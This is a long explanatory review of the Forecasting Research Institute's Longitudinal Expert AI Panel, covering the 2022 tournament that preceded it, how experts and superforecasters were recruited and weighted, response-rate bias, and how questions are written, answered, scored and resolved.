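# The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: How AI Experts and Superforecasters Forecast AI, Wave by Wave

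## What the panel is and the studies it grew out of

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey in which the same people answer forecasting questions about artificial intelligence roughly once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The panelists are AI experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and people who work on AI policy), "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate prediction in other fields, and members of the American public. Each round, which FRI calls a wave, has five or six questions on a theme. For example, panelists might forecast how well AI systems will do on a hard mathematics test by a given date, or what share of working hours in the United States will involve help from AI. They answer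 with numbers and write a short rationale for each.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced the project on 10 November 2025. The same day, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, with answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They justify the panel by arguing that people in the AI debate constantly make bold claims but rarely turn them into forecasts precise enough to be proven wrong. They also argue that because policymakers already consult experts on AI, it is worth recording what those experts expect and checking it later.

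The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives its mission as "advancing the science of forecasting for the public good". Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who helped to found it and whose earlier research set the standard for measuring forecasters' accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Craig Falls, an individual donor, fund LEAP. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant as announced is a year shorter than the panel's planned run. Open Philanthropy's declared concern about AI risk is a fair reason to look closely at who FRI invited and who accepted.

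### How to read a forecast

A probability forecast gives the percentage chance that something will happen. In the second wave, FRI asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one of them when FRI asked. The median expert said 60%. The outcome of this one event can't prove that forecast right or wrong, because a 60% forecast allows for both results. But people can check a forecaster's record over many forecasts, since about six in ten of the things the forecaster called 60% likely should happen.

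The "median expert" refers to the middle answer when the experts' answers are ordered from lowest to highest. Extreme answers hardly affect the median, so a panelist who said 100% on the prize problems raised it no more than one who said 61%. Murphy and colleagues review a good deal of evidence that the middle of a crowd's answers tends to be more accurate than most of the people in the crowd, because their individual errors partly cancel. This works best when those errors are independent of one another.

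Many of LEAP's questions concern a quantity, and for these FRI usually asks for three values. For example, to forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, each panelist gives one figure that the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, another with a 50% chance, and a third with a 75% chance. These answers are called quantile forecasts. The experts' medians for the three were 9%, 18% and 28%. The gap between the low and high values shows roughly how unsure a typical panelist was, though each median may come from a different person. The experts also disagreed with one another. A quarter of them put their middle value at 9% or lower, and another quarter put it above 30%.

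FRI resolves, or settles, each question once its date arrives, using a rule that it sets in advance and shows to the panelists. These rules can be long. In the first wave, FRI asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. FRI normally uses the score reported by Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, but the rule also covers cases where that score is missing or unreliable. If Epoch AI changes the problems, FRI will pay for a run on the original set. If reports stop because models have nearly maxed out the test, FRI will ask at least three outside experts. If the problems turn out to have been in a model's training data, FRI will adjust or discard the score. For some questions no outside figure will ever exist, so FRI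 plans to use the panelists' own answers on the later date.

The word "superforecaster" also has a fixed meaning. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament on difficult geopolitical and economic questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, the top 2% of whom were called superforecasters. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that the team won easily, even against professional intelligence analysts. LEAP uses the word for anyone who made that top 2% in at least one year, or who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most qualify through the IARPA tournament.

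Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mellers and others in which the superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of tournaments. Luck could give someone in a crowd of thousands the best score, but it would not produce accuracy for that long. This record doesn't show whether the superforecasters' skill carries over to AI. They earned their title by forecasting elections, wars and economic figures, mostly over short periods, and AI may be a different sort of subject.

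### The surveys before LEAP

Researchers have been asking AI experts about the future for over a decade. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published a survey in 2014, and Toby Walsh published another in 2017. The best-known series is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed people who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences and reported their answers in 2018 and 2024. Murphy and colleagues find five weaknesses in this literature and designed LEAP to reduce them.

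Earlier surveys may not represent expert opinion well because of who was invited and who replied. Most recruited people who had published at AI conferences. These researchers know how the systems work but don't necessarily know how fast hospitals or law firms will adopt them, and the surveys left out most of the economists and policy experts who study adoption. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. Müller and Bostrom found that researchers in theoretical AI were more likely to answer their survey and also more likely to worry about the effects of AI. In Grace's 2018 survey, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and both traits were associated with more optimistic views about when machines would reach human level. LEAP recruits from four professions and weights the answers to match the people invited, but weighting helps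 only to the extent that the traits it uses are related to people's forecasts.

Most of the surveys also ran only once, so each shows what people thought in a single year. Repeating a survey with new people is better, but some of any change in the average may come from the change of respondents. In 2022, two teams (Baobao Zhang's, and Zach Stein-Perlman's with Grace) partly avoided this problem by finding respondents who had also answered Grace's earlier survey and comparing their two sets of answers. Murphy and colleagues know of no other repeated sample of AI experts, and describe LEAP as the first continuous panel of them.

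Vague wording, an older problem, lets people with opposite views both claim afterwards that they were right. Researchers designed the earliest surveys to map opinion, so they did not try to avoid this. Grace and colleagues moved towards milestones that could in principle be checked, but in 2025 the Pew Research Center was still asking for opinions on AI's impact over the next twenty years without naming a measurable outcome. LEAP addresses the problem with detailed resolution rules, but they don't always work. In the third wave, FRI asked what share of classroom hours American schoolchildren would spend with AI tutoring tools, and had to drop the question from the analysis because panelists read it in opposite ways.

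Several of the surveys also asked about developments 10, 20 or 50 years away, and a government that has to decide something this year cannot wait until 2070 to learn which experts to believe. Murphy and colleagues propose asking the same people about the near and far future, then giving more weight on the far questions to those who do well on the near ones. LEAP's questions accordingly run from the end of 2025 to 2040. The idea is sensible, but it assumes that people who are good at short-run forecasts are also good at long-run ones, and FRI already had some evidence on that.

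The last weakness is that people may put little effort into their answers, because forecasting is tiring, experts are busy, and a flat fee pays the same for a careless answer as for a careful one. People may also use a survey to express what they hope or fear. LEAP offers prizes for accuracy and gives panelists background information and past data with each question. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90, and the median member of the public 29. Pew aims for ten to fifteen minutes in its main panel. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if everybody starts from the same background figures, their errors are less independent and the crowd loses some of its advantage.

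### The 2022 tournament

LEAP grew directly out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI held from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people, split almost evenly between superforecasters and specialists, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The questions covered periods from the next few years to the end of the century.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were supposed to argue with one another. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts of biological risk, everyone first submitted forecasts alone and then joined an online group, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists. The tournament had four stages, and most participants put in dozens of hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's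 *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament was a good way to find out whether disagreement about AI came from one side not having heard the other's best arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

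The participants might not have tried hard enough or might have talked past each other, so FRI ran a smaller and more intense version in the spring of 2023. In that study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not worked together for eight weeks. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Argument only partly explains the worried group's small fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

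The two groups in that study also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers should bring their views closer. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would report that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the groups. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes near-term facts will settle the long-term argument, although the groups could only rate the questions they had thought of.

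### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, compares the forecasts on those questions with what happened. Four of the questions concern AI capabilities. Three are about scores on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a very broad multiple-choice exam; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth is about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The institute's summary of the study, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual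 outcome of each question.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Score well above expectations | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Score well above expectations | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Score well above expectations | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

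Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more each time. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but four misses in the same direction are more serious. If the four events were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they are clearly not independent. Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, which could have produced all four results, so a forecaster who missed that one development could have been wrong four times because of it. The real error is therefore a good deal smaller than the multiplication suggests, though the published figures aren't enough to calculate how much smaller. The forecasters also stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month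 before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Over all 38 questions, the groups did about equally well, even though the experts did better on the questions in the table. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the explanation is climate technology, where the experts' forecasts were further off. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. On these questions the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate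 where the technology moved fast and less accurate where it didn't. Six questions are too few to show that experts generally do this, but the possibility is worth keeping in mind whenever LEAP's experts forecast more progress than its superforecasters.

The tournament's forecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Part of the reason is that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the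 trend rule.

The most awkward result for LEAP concerns long-term risk. FRI sorted the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their views on the risks up to 2100. The most accurate quarter held no distinctive view. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all near zero, and none was statistically significant. So as of 2025, accuracy in the tournament could not show whose views on long-term risk to trust.

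Near-term questions could still help pick out the people worth hearing on long-term ones. A real link might not show up in only thirty-eight questions, especially since a question does little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones when everybody thought the event unlikely and it didn't happen. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and some should separate people better. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

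### What LEAP does differently

Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as in many ways a follow-up to the tournament. Among other changes, they dropped the teams and debates. Panelists answer alone because discussion in 2022 had generally failed to resolve disagreements.

That reason is weaker than it looks, because debate can make individual forecasts more accurate even when it leaves two camps as far apart as ever. In the IARPA tournament, Tetlock and Mellers put their superforecasters into teams so that they would improve one another's forecasts. The better argument for working alone, and I think the decisive one for a survey, would be that a crowd's median is more accurate when people's errors are independent, and months of conversation tend to make those errors alike. FRI does lose the chance to see how a panelist responds to an objection, but the written rationales partly make up for this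 by recording why a person chose a number.

LEAP panelists also have to answer all, or almost all, of the questions in a wave. When people can choose their questions, a good score may only mean that they chose easy ones, and two forecasters who answered different sets are hard to compare. Tournament participants could keep revising their forecasts for months, but a LEAP panelist gives one forecast per question per wave. To track changes of mind, FRI asks the same question again in a later wave. It first did this in Wave 8, with a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

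The panel also adds five or six new questions every month, many of them due to resolve within a few years. This will give FRI far more AI results to score than the handful the tournament had produced by 2025. Murphy and colleagues plan to use these results to test again whether forecasters who are more accurate in the short run tend to hold any particular view of the long run. They expect much more precise answers as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030.

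## Who was recruited and how their answers are weighted

FRI wanted to recruit the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. No register of such people exists, so FRI used public sources to compile a list, called a sampling frame, for each of its four professions. In most cases it invited everyone who met a fixed standard, such as being among the most-cited authors. It drew names at random from some of the longer lists, such as those of company and think-tank staff.

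### The four lists

To recruit computer scientists, FRI started with OpenAlex, a database of academic papers and their citations. It took AI papers published since 2012 and picked the 200 authors with the most citations. Because this ranking favours people with long careers, FRI added 100 authors who had published their first paper within the past twelve years, ranked by citations per year. It also added lead authors whose papers reviewers had rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. The OpenAlex search covered a wide range of topics, including machine learning for finding minerals and for earthquake warnings, so a researcher could be selected without ever having worked on a language model.

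The economists came mainly from RePEc, a database of economics papers. FRI looked for the most-cited authors of papers on technological change that mention AI, and added 57 leading authors on growth and innovation in general (instead of the planned 50, because of a clerical error). It kept only those who had at least 400 citations or worked at a top-50 institution. FRI also invited 60 past and present members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists from every field, who need not have studied AI.

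For industry, FRI identified 20 leading AI laboratories by the computing power they used to train their models and by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. It then found 209 main contributors to those laboratories' latest models, though this method works badly for laboratories that don't publish contributors' names. FRI found another 370 people among the technical staff of private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks and the self-driving car company Waymo. Most of the industry list therefore came from companies that build or use AI but don't train the most advanced language models.

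The policy list covered 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within larger think tanks. FRI randomly selected five researchers from each where there were enough. It also invited staff of Epoch AI, the research group that created the FrontierMath test.

Panelists in all four professions also came from two other sources. The first was *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, which together named 173 people, 12 of whom joined the panel. The second was referrals. FRI asked the people it had invited to suggest two others they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. Asking for people they expected to disagree with was a good idea, because recruiting through personal contacts can easily fill a panel with people who think alike. Referrals had to meet the standard for one of the other lists or have over 1,000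 citations (over 300 for a student or recent PhD), but this ruled out only seven of those who enrolled.

### How many took part

Too few people accepted at first, so FRI invited more authors and company staff, professors from the top ten computer science departments, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. It also wrote to more researchers at think tanks where fewer than a fifth had responded, which should have made the policy group less dependent on a few institutions with high response rates. The counts below come from Murphy and colleagues, and the response rates are calculated from those counts.

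| Profession | First list | Extended list | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The participants in this table add up to 280, but Murphy and colleagues report 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The table groups people by the list on which FRI found them, while the figures for the 339 group them by where they said they worked when they enrolled. For example, someone FRI found through a well-cited computer science paper may now work for an AI company. This difference can change the size of each group, but it doesn't explain why the totals differ by 59.

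Murphy and colleagues don't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out the referrals. If all 59 were referrals, about a third of the 172 people referred would have accepted, which is believable for people a colleague had recommended. The overall response rate is low either way, rising only from 7% to about 8% if we count all 339 experts and add the 172 referrals to the people invited.

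The experts who joined are well qualified, but most are not famous. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors and ten are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. The group's median citation count is 7,100, compared with about 138,000 for the people FRI first found through OpenAlex, partly because FRI also sought young researchers with strong conference papers. Of the 76 people in the industry group, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group is the largest, and 75 of its 119 members come from 17 organisations, including Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI, AI Now and the Future of Life Institute.

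### Comparing groups with different response rates

FRI invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part, a response rate of 90%. The experts' response rate was 7% or 8%. This difference matters because LEAP compares the two groups' forecasts.

Missing people skew an average more when there are more of them and when they differ more from those who answered. If r is the response rate, the average of the answers received differs from the average for everyone invited by (1 − r) × (the respondents' average − the nonrespondents' average). Suppose the experts and superforecasters would have the same average if everyone answered, but in both groups the people who took part put the chance of some AI breakthrough 10 percentage points higher than the people who didn't. The superforecasters' average would be about 1 point too high, because only a tenth of them are missing, and the experts' average would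 be about 9 points too high. The survey would then show a gap of about 8 points between the groups.

A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, and it's hard to guess which way any bias would run. People who think AI is overrated may not want to spend an hour a month on it, but those who expect it to transform the world within five years may be too busy working on it to take part. The response rates are a reason for caution only about small differences between experts and superforecasters, which could result from who chose to reply.

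The superforecasters' 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because they earned their title by answering forecasting questions month after month, which had already screened out people who dislike doing that. The members of the public went through a similar filter. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks, and about 1,400 people ended up taking part. FRI describes them as "especially engaged". It later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, since it had too few of both, and it weights the public's answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can correct the share of older Republicans, for example, but those in the sample are still largely people who enjoy long forecasting studies.

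### What kinds of experts replied

FRI can check for bias among the experts by comparing those who took part with everyone on its first lists. The two groups are similar on some traits. Half of the respondents had more than ten years' experience in their field, compared with 56% of those invited. Among the most-cited computer scientists, respondents averaged 120,000 citations and invitees averaged 148,000.

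The people who responded differed more from those invited on two other traits. One is affiliation with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about the risks of AI. Murphy and colleagues found such ties among 14% of the people invited but 28% of those who responded. This difference deserves particular attention because Open Philanthropy, which has close links to the movement, funded the study. FRI counted anyone who identified with the movement, whose employer had ever received money from it, or who worked on AI safety or catastrophic risks, so the 28% includes people who would not call themselves effective altruists. Some of the doubling may come from measurement, since it is easier to learn how people describe themselves once they have joined the panel.

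The other trait is working at a top AI laboratory, which was true of 18% of the people invited but only 8% of the respondents. The panel therefore underrepresents the people who see new models first, and it overrepresents people who worry about what those models might do.

### How raking works

FRI corrects for these imbalances with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Each respondent starts with a weight of 1. The pollster adjusts the weights so that the sample has the right share of people with one trait, does the same for each of the other traits in turn, and repeats the cycle until all the shares are about right.

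For example, suppose 28 of 100 respondents have ties to effective altruism and 8 work at top laboratories, the same proportions as in LEAP. Suppose also that 2 people belong to both groups. This number is invented, because Murphy and colleagues don't give the real overlap. The targets are 14 for respondents with ties to effective altruism and 18 for laboratory employees.

1. The 28 people with ties should count as 14, so each gets a weight of 14 ÷ 28 = 0.50. The other 72 should count as 86, so each gets 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19.
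2. With these weights, the 8 laboratory employees count as 8.17 people, but they should count as 18. Their weights go up by a factor of 18 ÷ 8.17 = 2.20. Everyone else's go down by a factor of 82 ÷ 91.83 = 0.89, which keeps the total at 100.
3. The second step has disturbed the first. People with ties to the movement now count as 13.8 and not 14, so their weights go up slightly and the others' go down slightly. After that, both shares are correct to within a rounding error, and the process can stop.

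| Type of respondent | Number | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, top laboratory | 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| No ties, top laboratory | 6 | 1.19 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Ties, works elsewhere | 26 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| No ties, works elsewhere | 66 | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

To find the weighted median, FRI can then sort the answers from lowest to highest and add up their weights until they reach half of the total. In this example, a laboratory employee without ties to the movement counts almost six times as much as someone with ties who works elsewhere. The drawback is that six people now carry about 16% of the total weight, so if they are unusual, the result will be too.

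FRI weights its experts' answers by raking on eight traits: ties to effective altruism, employment at a top laboratory, age, gender, continent, education, years of experience and profession. The targets come from the first lists rather than the extended ones, because the extensions changed the mix of people. Experts who joined through later invitations or referrals still count in the results, but they don't affect the targets. For profession, FRI gives each of the four professions a quarter of the weight instead of using the lists. Otherwise policy experts, who are 35% of the panel, would carry the most weight.

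The weighted sample is close to the targets. Among the people who answered the first wave, weighting cut the share with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, a little below the target. It raised the share at top laboratories from 8% to 16% and the average age from 37 to 40. It also raised the share with a postgraduate degree from 77% to 79%, further above the target of 75%.

FRI doesn't reweight the superforecasters. With 60 of 67 taking part there is little nonresponse to correct.

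### What reweighting changed

Murphy and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by calculating each group's median forecasts with and without them. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the group's unweighted forecasts, a measure of their spread, to compare questions about dollars with questions about percentages. A value of 0.1 means weighting raised the median by a tenth of a standard deviation.

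| Wave | Group | Largest fall | Median change | Mean change | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts | −0.24 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Public | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Experts | −0.38 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Public | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Experts | −0.23 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Public | −0.21 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

Weighting has little effect on the median forecast for most questions. If the experts' forecasts on a question had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a change of −0.03 standard deviations would lower the median by less than half a point. The largest fall, −0.38, would lower it by nearly 6 points, so weighting can still make a noticeable difference on individual questions. Many of the changes are zero, probably partly because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many experts answer exactly 20%, the weights can change considerably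 without moving the median from 20%.

Cutting the influence of people with ties to effective altruism by more than half, and doubling that of laboratory employees, leaves the general picture the same. This is good evidence that the panel's forecasts don't depend on effective altruists' enthusiasm for taking part. However, while FRI weights the medians it reports, it had not yet weighted the statistical tests that compare groups. When Murphy and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters differ significantly on a question, the test still uses the unweighted panel, with 28% effective altruists and 8% laboratory staff.

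The check is much less reassuring about nonresponse in general. Raking corrects only for traits that FRI measured, and it assumes that respondents think like nonrespondents with the same traits. For example, one economist might use AI every day and expect it to change everything, while another of the same age, with a similar career at a similar American university, tried it once and lost interest. If only the first accepts the invitation, raking treats her as a stand-in for the second, and giving her a larger weight only makes her views count for more. FRI can't weight by enthusiasm about AI because nobody has data on how enthusiastic the people on its lists are.

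The medians may have stayed steady because the traits FRI measured have little to do with what people forecast. If so, adjusting for those traits could not have removed much bias, even if there was a lot. Murphy and colleagues concede that their variables may not capture all the variation in opinion. A more direct test for bias would be to put one or two LEAP questions to a sample of the people who declined and compare their answers with the panel's.

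### Drop-out and low-effort answers

A panel can also become less representative as people leave. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. Normally, most dropouts happen early, when people who joined out of curiosity find out how much work the panel is.

However, both percentages seem to describe the whole panel, not just the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Even if all 339 experts had answered the first wave, a drop to 277 would be only 18%. Murphy and colleagues also break down the fall between the second and third waves by expert group: 1.7% for economists, 4.7% for computer scientists, 5.3% for industry employees and 7.2% for policy experts. Together these come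 to about 5% for the experts, and the figure falls to 4% only if we include the superforecasters and the public. So the experts probably stayed on at a higher rate than the paper suggests after the first wave, and at a slightly lower rate after the second.

FRI removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public for not trying. They had averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per rationale. FRI required both signs because some honest panelists finish quickly. Several of them skip questions on which they have inside information, as an employee of an AI company might. The rule is lenient, since someone can rush and still stay in by writing a dozen words per question, but a stricter rule could have excluded people who simply think fast.

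The size of the panel is harder to track after the third wave. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the fourth wave, doesn't give the number of respondents. FRI also lets people join late, so the respondents change somewhat from wave to wave, as they did in the earlier repeated surveys. For the question it repeated in the eighth wave, FRI matched 264 panelists to their earlier answers.

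## How forecasts are collected, scored and pooled

FRI finds ideas for questions in academic papers, policy reports, other forecasting sites and the public claims of AI company leaders. Its academic advisers and the panelists suggest more. The staff turn each idea into a question they can settle later. A third-wave question about how much of Americans' working time involves generative AI is a useful example to follow from draft to score.

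### Writing the question

Murphy and colleagues sort LEAP's questions into five categories. Inputs are what drives AI progress, such as investment and electricity. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, usually measured by a score on a hard test. Adoption is how widely and intensively people use AI, and impacts are the effects on society, such as lost jobs or accidents. Each scenario describes one possible future made up of many outcomes. The work-hours question is about adoption.

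Panelists give a probability for an event that will either happen or not, and quantiles for most quantities. For a few quantities, they give only a point estimate (a single best guess). For example, they estimate the share of LEAP's experts who will agree at the end of 2030 that invented or inaccurate answers are still a serious limitation of AI systems. FRI based that question on replies from the first wave, when it asked panelists to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. It grouped the replies into seven types for the second wave.

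Forecasting tournaments normally divide a quantity's possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each bin, according to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Whoever draws the bins has to guess the plausible range, and that guess can influence the answers. Asking for quantiles instead lets panelists set the range themselves.

For the work-hours question, panelists forecast the share at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Their forecasts are compared with estimates from future editions of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which relies on workers reporting their own AI use. A panelist who expects people to stop noticing the AI in their software should therefore forecast a lower share than she believes to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many panelists reasoned this way in the second wave, giving low forecasts for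 the share of scientific papers whose abstracts mention AI methods because they thought AI would become too ordinary to mention. Tying a question to a published measure makes it possible to settle, but a low forecast then doesn't always mean that the panelist expects little AI use.

### The baseline

In the background information for the work-hours question, panelists read that the St. Louis study, a survey of 3,216 people, estimated the share at 1.3% to 5.4%. FRI also gave them a baseline of 2.0% for September 2024 and described it as the average of that range, but the average is about 3.4%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. For November 2024, they now use 4.1%, the midpoint of the 1.6% to 6.6% range in a newer version.

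The revised baseline makes the forecasts harder to interpret. The median expert's 18% for 2030 is nine times the baseline that panelists saw but only about four times the revised one. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth would have answered 37% with the right baseline, while one who pictured what offices will be like in 2030 would still have answered 18%. The forecast alone is not enough to tell which method an expert used. The forecasts for the end of 2025, the earliest date, have another problem, because anyone who expected a rise from 2% to 3% gave a value below the revised figure for 2024.

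*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the pull of a number people have just seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It credits LEAP with addressing some of these by asking the same people repeatedly. I don't think repetition helps much with anchoring, since people who see the same baseline twice can be anchored twice. If FRI asks the question again with the corrected baseline, it will also be hard to tell how much of any change comes from the correction and how much from a year of AI news. FRI could separate the two effects by showing each baseline to half the panel.

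### Entering a forecast

Panelists fill in the survey on a website called Quorum. They can drag points on a chart that extends the past data into the future, or type numbers into boxes. For the work-hours question, they enter nine numbers, three quantiles for each of three dates. Panelists can change their answers for a short time after a wave opens, and FRI uses the last version.

The website should reject impossible answers, but some get through when people edit their answers. FRI moves a value outside the possible range to the nearest limit. It discards a person's forecast on a question if the quantiles are out of order, such as when the 25th percentile is higher than the median. It also raised forecasts below 19% for FrontierMath, the mathematics test, to 19%, because a model had already scored that much and the best score to date can't fall. On the employment question, it lowered forecasts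 of job growth above 4,000 percentage points to that level. These corrections affected less than 1% of forecasts.

The experts' written rationales averaged 92 words, and 8% of them were longer than 200 words, compared with 23% of the superforecasters'. FRI gives prizes for the best rationales. People and language models judge them together, using criteria that FRI keeps secret so that forecasters can't tailor their rationales to them. The second wave had ten prizes of $200 each.

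The rationales are also the best way to check whether people understood a question. In the second wave, FRI asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. Most people with high forecasts interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly, while some with low forecasts wondered whether older statistical methods would count. Part of the gap between their forecasts therefore came from different understandings of the term.

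### Pay and effort

FRI pays experts $2,000 a year for completing all the surveys, normally twelve, and pays superforecasters $1,000. Members of the public get $8 a survey. The last column below shows the fee divided by the median time each group spent on a survey in the first three waves.

| Group | Fee per survey | Median time | Fee per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
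| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8.00 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The true hourly rates are probably lower, because the timer stops whenever a panelist leaves the survey page, even to look something up. FRI itself puts the public's rate at $13.71 an hour, which would mean 35 minutes per survey.

Superforecasters spent twice as long as experts for half the fee, so money doesn't determine how hard people work. Many superforecasters have forecast as a hobby for years and may enjoy it. Experts spent slightly more than the 30 to 40 minutes that FRI tells them to expect. A wave has five or six questions, so they spent seven to nine minutes on each, reading the background, choosing up to nine numbers and writing a paragraph. This is far more care than most surveys get, but it leaves little time to work out a forecast from scratch. Experts may need less time because they already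 know the subject, and you can't tell from the times alone whose forecasts will be better.

The fee is the same however good the answers are, and FRI can't award its prizes for accuracy until it knows what happened.

### How FRI settles a question

FRI prefers to settle questions with outside evidence, which it calls ground truth, such as a published figure or independent research it commissions. For the share of US electricity that AI uses, it will rely on sources such as the US Energy Information Administration. If none has a credible figure, it will consult at least three experts.

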